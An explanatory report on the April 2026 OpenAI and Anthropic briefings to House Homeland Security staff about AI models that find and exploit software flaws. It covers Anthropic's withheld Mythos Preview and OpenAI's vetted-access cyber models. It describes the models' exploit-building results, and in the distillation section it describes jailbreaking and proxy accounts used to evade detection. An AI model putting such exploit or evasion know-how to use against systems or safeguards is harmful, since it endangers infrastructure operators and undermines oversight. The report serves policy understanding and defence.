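# The April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefings to House staff on AI cyber threats

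## What happened in the April 2026 briefings

On 23 April 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee on new AI models that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic had announced sixteen days earlier that it would not offer its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI was offering its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users whose identity and purpose it had checked. Both companies were also working with federal agencies to decide who in the government would get access.

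The public learned of the sessions five days later, on 28 April, from Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Most of what outsiders know comes from that short article, which is based on an unnamed committee aide's account, statements from the two companies, and a statement from the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a Republican from New York. Nearly all the details come from the aide, who described two separate "classified" briefings on recent developments in frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) and their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The aide said the briefings also touched on a White House memo about Chinese copying of American AI. The aide called the sessions "proactive engagement", which suggests that no particular attack prompted them.

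OpenAI told Axios that it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week and had also briefed the White House. Anthropic's spokesperson said the session was one of the company's regular conversations with congressional staff about what its models can do and what that means for national security. Garbarino spoke in general terms about partnership between industry and government, using AI for defence, and protecting American AI from China. He said meetings like these help make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions."

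Little more is known about what happened inside the briefings. Axios did not report who attended, who spoke for the companies, whether either company demonstrated its model, or what the staff asked. The aide named subjects but gave no findings. The alarmed remarks by House members at the end of the Axios article relate to a different event, a closed demonstration on 22 April of AI models without their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes that demonstration.

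### The security terms and the two models

Four computer security terms recur throughout the dispute, and a front-door lock can illustrate them. Suppose a popular brand of lock springs open when someone lifts the handle at a certain angle. That weakness is a vulnerability, which in software means a flaw that could let someone misuse the system. It is a zero-day as long as the lock's maker doesn't know about it. Lifting the handle at that angle is the exploit, which in software means working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The improved part that the maker sends to customers is the patch, which in software means a change that removes the vulnerability, and it works only where someone installs it.

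To attack software, an attacker must first find a weakness and then design an exploit for it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats these as separate skills. Anthropic's announcement drew so much attention because the company reported a large gain in both at once.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

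GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less security work and to handle extra tasks, such as examining a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI introduced it on 14 April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), for vetted users in the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting different kinds of model, though news reports tended to present the two as rival "cyber models". Anthropic was holding back a new and more capable model. OpenAI already had GPT-5.4 in wide use with safeguards, and it restricted a more permissive variant. It said its existing safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of its current models. The difference mattered to the committee because its staff were not simply comparing a strict and a relaxed policy on the same kind of product.

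Accounts also differ on how many organisations had Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, from the week of the briefings, put the number at around 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the federal government. Anthropic had named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and spoke of "over 40 additional organizations", for a total of more than fifty.

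### Why this committee, and why water systems

The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for cyber defence. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. At a December 2025 hearing, whose transcript the committee published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that the department and CISA help shape how federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators respond to new threats, while Congress checks that security keeps up as everyone adopts new technology. The committee's influence over AI companies is therefore mostly indirect. It can question them, and it can press CISA, which is supposed to help everyone else defend themselves but reportedly did not have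 Mythos Preview.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, water and hospitals. In its report on the April sessions, Axios singled out the "under-resourced" parts of it. A large bank has staff whose job is to install a patch the day it is released. A small town's water utility may run old equipment that it cannot easily take out of service, and it may have nobody whose main job is security. If AI helps attackers find flaws and build exploits faster, but the utility takes just as long to install patches, the utility will be exposed for longer. Many government agencies face a similar problem because, as Axios noted, they depend on old systems that are hard to secure and patch.

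This concern predated Mythos Preview. Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025), written on the day of the December hearing, warned that hostile states or criminals might use AI to automate their attacks on hospitals, water utilities and the power grid. In June, two months after the April sessions, witnesses still stressed that state and local bodies needed to improve basic security practice, or AI tools for defence would do less good, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership* (2026).

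Two days before the briefings, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told an audience of federal officials that the company's approach would let more organisations, including local water utilities, use advanced AI tools, Axios reported. It is unknown whether anyone made that argument to the committee's staff on 23 April, as the aide spoke of critical infrastructure in general.

### From 7 to 28 April

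| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and adds tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 16 April | OpenAI names the first organisations taking part in that programme |
| 21 April | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defence practitioners |
| 22 April | The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances a bill against the copying of American AI models |
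| 23 April | OpenAI and Anthropic brief Homeland Security Committee staff; the White House issues its memo on Chinese copying; OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 28 April | Axios reports the briefings |

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named participants in the company's access programme two days after the programme was expanded. On 21 April, OpenAI demonstrated its model to people from across the government and the national security agencies, most of whom oversee day-to-day cyber work. Committee staff got their session two days later. A source told Axios that government applicants to the programme had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. In the same week as the demonstration, OpenAI began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership, which are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Anthropic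 found it harder to work with the government because the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the day of the briefings. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, and OpenAI began offering the model that day to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models got access a day later. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "High" on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities, the same level as GPT-5.4. It said the new model was more capable than GPT-5.4 in this area but did not reach the top level, "Critical". It also added stricter filters for risky security requests and warned that some users might find them annoying at first.

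While staff were hearing about a restricted variant of GPT-5.4, OpenAI was releasing a successor, GPT-5.5, to ordinary subscribers, with filters and usage monitoring as the main defences. The aide's phrase "recent frontier model developments" is broad enough to include GPT-5.5, but Axios did not report whether OpenAI brought it up. OpenAI did touch on the committee's subject in the GPT-5.5 announcement, where it wrote that it was exploring with government partners how AI could help protect the power grid and local water supplies.

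### The memo on Chinese distillation

The White House memo came out on the same Thursday. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote it to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused foreign actors, most of them based in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models.

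Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, often millions, through the interface that the developer sells to programmers. The copier then trains a second model on the saved questions and answers until it gives similar answers to similar questions. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's computers or stealing the model. In Kratsios's description, the deceit involved makes it an attack. He wrote of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", a phrase quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

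According to Axios, Kratsios argued that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can also remove guardrails. He doubted that the copies were as good as they looked, and said that anyone who builds on them should have little confidence in the result. He promised that the administration would share intelligence about the campaigns and their tactics with American AI companies, and would help the private sector develop defences.

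Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* records that Kratsios claimed to have government information supporting the accusation. But his memo named no companies, as Defense One (2026) pointed out, and the most specific public figures came from one of the firms that briefed the committee that day. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach, and this helps explain why such traffic is hard to spot. The same month, OpenAI had written to another House committee about DeepSeek's attempts to distil its models. The claims are detailed, and both companies are well placed to see their own traffic but also stand to gain commercially if Washington acts against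 cheaper Chinese rivals.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require official assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security.

Kratsios's memo was about copying models in general, but it was clearly relevant to a session on models that can hack. Limiting access to a dangerous capability works only until somebody else has it, and Anthropic itself had predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Distillation is one way they could spread, but it requires answers from the original model, and a model that about fifty chosen organisations can query offers fewer opportunities to collect them than one on general sale. The February accusations predate the announcement of Mythos Preview, so they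 are not evidence that anyone had copied its abilities.

### "One of the first", "classified" and "delayed"

Axios called the sessions "one of the first briefings that lawmakers have had" with the big AI companies about the cyber threat from their new models. This is true of Anthropic only in a narrow sense. CyberScoop reported in November 2025 that the same committee had asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about a spying campaign, probably Chinese, in which hackers used Claude to automate parts of their work. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified in public before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December 2025. Members asked a good deal about the campaign, which had targeted about 30 organisations around the world, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum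 computing*.

At the December hearing, Graham said companies would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" to tell the government about new AI threats as they found them, according to Axios. In hindsight, his request sounds like a description of the April sessions. OpenAI was not among the four witnesses at that hearing. By its own account, it briefed several other committees in the same week of April, so this session was not special for OpenAI either. Garbarino had also been holding private roundtables with technology executives. The audience on 23 April consisted of staff, although Axios referred to lawmakers. The sessions seem to have been little more than an early briefing for this committee on these particular models.

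The word "classified" comes from the aide. In the US government, it means that officials have formally marked the information as secret and that only people with a security clearance may hear it. A closed briefing only keeps out the press and the public. Three weeks later, CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* referred to a "recent closed briefing" by Anthropic and OpenAI for the committee, and reported that committee Democrats were requesting a classified briefing with Anthropic.

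The two reports can both be right. A classified session is also closed, and Democrats may have wanted members to receive the same briefing that staff had received in April. The aide may just as well have used "classified" loosely to mean private. Neither company used the word in the statements Axios quoted. As long as the claim rests on one unnamed person, "closed" is the safer description, and the aide's word is not enough to conclude that staff heard government secrets about the models.

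Anthropic had not promised a public release of Mythos Preview. "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," the company wrote on 7 April. In the model's system card, the technical report that developers publish with a new model, Anthropic said that it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities. Axios wrote that the company had "held off on a public release", which could easily be paraphrased as "delayed", but a delay normally means that a release is still coming.

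Anthropic hoped to eventually release other models of the same class, rather than Mythos Preview itself, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. That took nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and offered a less restricted sister model, Claude Mythos 5, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

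## Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic explained its decision on the day it announced the model. The fullest account is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a long technical post by the company's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

According to the post, Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged as Anthropic's general model got better at writing code, reasoning and working on its own. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. The skill helps people repair software as well as attack it. Other developers' models are improving too, so similar abilities will soon spread. Anthropic therefore argued that the organisations that maintain the most widely used software should get the model first, so that they can fix the flaws it finds before then.

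The claim about training supports the prediction that the hacking skill will spread. If the skill comes from general coding ability rather than from specific training in hacking, which a developer could leave out, any company that improves its model's coding will probably improve its hacking too, and Anthropic can't prevent that by withholding its own model.

Until that spring, Anthropic had thought that its models favoured defenders, who can patch a flaw without needing an exploit. In March it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was also good at exploiting them, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called one of the main reasons for the limited rollout in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts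 of an attack and then combine them. The model also lowered the skill that an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had left it to work overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

Carlini and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. Some people feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a standard part of defence. The researchers expect the same of language models once developers routinely use them to fix code before releasing it. In the meantime, attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly. The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, and someone with rare skills still has to turn a crash into an exploit. The researchers partly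 concede this when they warn that some protections work mainly by making an attack tedious, and that these may weaken when a model can do the tedious work.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. This supports acting quickly, but it also means withholding the model could give defenders months of extra time at most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models. By the company's account, it could have sold the model to everyone without breaking that policy. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

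### How the model searched for flaws

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems. They then gave the model a one-paragraph instruction, essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, picked out possible weaknesses and ran the program to test them, as many times as it needed. Finally, it either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw and the steps to reproduce it.

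The researchers first had the model score every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines a few constants would get a 1, and a file that handles data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, beginning with the highest-scoring files. Each copy started from a different file so that they did not all find the same flaw. Another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important, which removed genuine flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human contractors then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. The checking kept bad reports from overwhelming maintainers, but it was slow, and the researchers gave that as one reason why maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

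Most of the flaws in the post are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The researchers chose them partly because a standard tool detects such errors reliably, which makes false reports easy to weed out. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. The researchers said that Mythos Preview found these reliably too, but that they could not check them nearly as well.

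### What the company's tests found

The contrast between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was sharpest in a test on Firefox. The researchers had each model try to build exploits for vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the browser, all of which were patched in the next. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

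The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the target imitated one part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, or other layers of defence. Most of the 181 successes came from very few flaws. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, puts full success, meaning full control of the target, at 72.4% of attempts, which equals 181 out of 250. Its companion page *Firefox 147* reports that this rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic left out the two easiest flaws, although about 85% of attempts still made some progress. Without those two flaws, Opus 4.6 had a full success rate of about zero.

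A broader test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each model got one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into these programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). The earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten programs, all of them fully patched, while the earlier models took full control of none. That is about one success in 700 tries, but an attacker who can afford thousands of tries may need only one success in a widely used program.

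The researchers also tested known vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. From a list of 100, the model selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the two exploits that the post describes in detail took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Patches for these flaws had been out for over a year. That matters for organisations like the small water utility, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks. The post says this now happens much faster and without human help, and it urges everyone to install updates sooner.

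After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence. In nearly a dozen cases, however, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* therefore goes too far in taking the remote failures to mean that the model could not exploit the Linux flaws it found.

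Tom's Hardware had a better point when it noted that the claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities relied on 198 manual reviews. Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues then projected that, if the remaining reports held up equally well, they had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The result may not apply to the remaining reports, because the contractors normally received the ones that already looked most severe. A random sample of 198 would have been large enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points.

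Later figures let outsiders check the projection. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, outside security firms had rated 1,868 of them and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 88.0% of cases, almost the same share as in April. The firms agreed less often on the 302 flaws that Claude models had rated critical. They gave the same rating to only 170 of these (56%) and lowered most of the others to high. If the April reports followed the same pattern, many of the thousand "critical" flaws were high severity instead.

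The maintainers, who know the software best, rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for the flaws that both had assessed. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and the model doesn't know. That may account for part of the gap, but the maintainers' ratings also reflect how much a flaw matters to the people who have to fix it.

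Agreement on severity doesn't measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raised this problem in April, noting that similar models had described plausible vulnerabilities in code that was already correct. Later figures on the dashboard are fairly reassuring. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%, although this count includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

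The post reports that searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The search produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The average cost was several hundred dollars per finding, which is still very cheap for work that normally needs an expert.

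### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a free library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. The model searched it in several hundred runs for roughly $10,000 and found, among other things, a sixteen-year-old flaw.

The program divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The programmers used 65,535, the largest number that fits in the table, to mark blocks that had no slice yet. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but nothing in the program stopped the slice counter from reaching 65,535. If a real slice got that number, the program would mistake an empty place for part of the picture and write data where it shouldn't.

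The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic said that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line does harm only when the counter holds one particular value, which requires a frame with tens of thousands of slices, and random inputs are very unlikely to include one. A careful reader of the code could notice without producing such a frame that the two numbers might collide, but no human reviewer did.

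FFmpeg's developers have patched the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place and they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The example is good evidence that the model could find flaws that years of testing had missed, but it provides little evidence about the danger of releasing the model.

A seventeen-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system supports that part of the argument much better. The flaw allowed a stranger on the internet to take full control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found it and built an exploit for it without help after the first instruction. An outside research company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

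### The design of Project Glasswing

The launch partners were mostly companies whose products other organisations depend on. Besides Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, they were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The more than forty other organisations also build or maintain critical software. The idea is that if Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer. None of the named partners was a water utility, a hospital or a local government, so such organisations would benefit only indirectly.

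Partners were to search their own systems and open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave open-source organisations $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

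The credits were worth up to twenty-five times as much as the donations, and they paid for use of Anthropic's own product. They helped organisations find flaws, but people still had to check the reports and write the patches. In May Anthropic itself wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities, and no longer by finding them.

The company had promised a public report within 90 days and published a first one on 22 May, after 45 days. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually take over large projects of this kind.

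In the technical post, Anthropic's researchers advised everyone outside the programme to start using the models already on sale. They said that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. By the company's own account, then, anyone, including attackers, could already buy a model that was good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, found more of them and could also build the exploits.

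### The sealed evidence

On 7 April over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it would not describe them. Schneier on Security accepted that this was the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long asked for, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Outsiders could examine the few patched flaws, but could not count the unpatched ones or judge how serious they were. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, and Epoch AI later concluded from public benchmarks that it was a major advance in building exploits.

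Anthropic responded by publishing cryptographic commitments. A mathematical function turns a document, such as a report on a flaw, into a short code called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash, or write a different document that produces the same one. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash in April and the report after the patch. Anyone could then hash the report and check that the result matched the published one, confirming that the company had that exact document in April.

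The post lists fifteen such hashes, for reports and exploits concerning web browsers, operating systems, cryptography software, a phone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The researchers acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents until someone sees the document, which is the method's main limit. The file could be empty. Fifteen hashes also couldn't show whether there were thousands more flaws.

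The company promised to reveal each document once the disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen hashes and none of the documents. One of the fifteen concerned a flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement, so secrecy was no longer a reason to withhold that document.

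Since May Anthropic has kept a much larger public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. By then nearly a hundred records in the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software vulnerabilities, were for flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Some of these seem to match the April descriptions, including a certificate-checking flaw in the cryptography library Botan and a flaw in the virtual machine monitor Firecracker. But the ledger uses a longer type of hash and a different document format, so an entry there can't be used to check an April commitment, even if it describes the same flaw. Anthropic would have to publish the original document, unchanged to the last character. Judging by its July post and the November dashboard, it had not published any of the fifteen originals.

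The new ledger lets readers check many more claims. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can normally download the underlying document and test it against the hash once a flaw's disclosure period ends. The company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date, and can't find out what it was. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 listed as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

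The dates are another weakness. A commitment is supposed to prove that its author had a document by a certain day, but the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's internal records, and Anthropic says it can be earlier than the day the company computed or first published the hash. The fifteen April hashes don't have this problem because they have been public since the announcement.

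## OpenAI's case for giving verified defenders access

OpenAI shared Anthropic's forecast that strong hacking ability would soon spread, but disagreed about who should have such models in the meantime. Anthropic began with organisations that maintain the most widely used software, while OpenAI wanted to reach as many defenders as it could verify. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published about a week after the briefings, sets out the company's argument. In the introduction, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that limiting these systems to "a very small number of approved partners" misses the main problem, because attackers will not wait. Criminals could already do real harm with weaker models, so in OpenAI's view a tight restriction would mostly hold back defenders. Baker did not name Anthropic, but the description fits Project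 Glasswing.

OpenAI wrote in its April announcement that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and on how much access that user has. A request to find the weaknesses in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the programmer who will fix them or from a thief. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had made this point in February, when the company started the programme as a pilot. A filter that checks only the request has to serve both people or refuse both, but the company can treat them differently if it knows who is asking.

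OpenAI also said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria, mainly identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. In practice, the company still judges which applicants matter. By November, its help page warned that approval was not automatic and would depend partly on the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security vendor meets that test far more easily than a small town's water utility. Anthropic used similar reasoning to pick its partners.

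Small defenders were central to OpenAI's public case, and Chris Lehane had used water utilities as his example in Washington. The action plan is more cautious, acknowledging that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities "lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models directly". OpenAI meant to reach them through intermediaries, such as firms that run security for other organisations, large vendors and programmes that CISA supports. The help would still be indirect, but unlike Project Glasswing's, it could extend to a utility's own network, including old, unpatched equipment.

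In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion for this purpose in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money covers training, technical support and cheaper access. Part of it is a discount on OpenAI's own products, much like Anthropic's credits.

Finally, OpenAI argued that safeguards should grow with each release. It began safety training specific to hacking with GPT-5.2 and added more safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. It said it could not wait for a single future threshold to add safeguards, because people were already getting stronger results from existing models by giving them more computing time and better tools. By releasing models in steps, the company hoped to learn how people misuse them while the stakes were lower.

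### Three levels of access

Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels in April. The lowest level let anyone use OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI had trained those models to refuse clearly malicious requests, and separate programs called classifiers scanned the traffic for signs of misuse. Honest security workers often triggered these safeguards too.

At the next level, users proved who they were. Individuals sent a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processed, and businesses applied through their OpenAI representative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). Approved users got the same models with fewer interruptions. The rules still barred them from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission.

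Users who went through further vetting could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could reverse-engineer compiled programs. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Malware and most commercial software reach users only as machine instructions, so an analyst who wants to know what a suspicious file does, or whether a supplier's product has a flaw, must work backwards from them. The same skill helps attackers look for vulnerabilities in software whose makers keep the source code secret.

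OpenAI said it might limit the use of such models where it could not see what customers were doing. One example was Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. Businesses with confidential code have good reason to want this, but it removes the records OpenAI would need to spot misuse later. Third-party platforms, where users reach the model through another company, raised a similar concern.

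OpenAI later relaxed these limits. By late November, customers could access some of the restricted models through Amazon's cloud. According to OpenAI's help page, a project using GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, could have Zero Data Retention if the customer set up the Private Safety Processing feature.

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, but only a few hundred users would get GPT-5.4-Cyber at first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. OpenAI also said that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. It did not list the vulnerabilities in the announcement or explain what it meant by "contributed". The fixes came before GPT-5.4-Cyber's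 release, so they are evidence that AI can help with repairs but little evidence about whether tiered access works.

### What the "High" rating triggers

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under an internal policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model rates High in cybersecurity, roughly, if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating both finding useful vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The policy requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

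OpenAI had anticipated this level. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden token, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company would plan as though each new model could reach High.

The top rating, Critical, is much more demanding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased general model, was at this level. It paused internal work with Astra that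 did not meet stricter security controls, and set up monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra broadly in September despite its Critical rating, but did not make all of its hacking abilities equally available, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explained. Only approved customers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High. The company was deciding who could use a model mainly by how readily the model complied with risky requests, and relying on safeguards to contain the abilities of the models it sold to everyone. This approach follows from OpenAI's argument in April, but a failure of Astra's safeguards would expose a more dangerous model than a similar failure on GPT-5.4.

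### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to Daybreak

On 7 May, two weeks after the briefings, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse less, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with verified access for most security work.

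The company illustrated the levels with two requests. When a user asked for a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability, the default GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a check for affected versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified user but refused to run it against a live system, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, need to run exploits against live systems, but if they are mistaken about who owns a system, they are attacking it without permission.

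OpenAI reorganised the programme in the summer under the name Daybreak. In June it gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. In August it split verified access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red added specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

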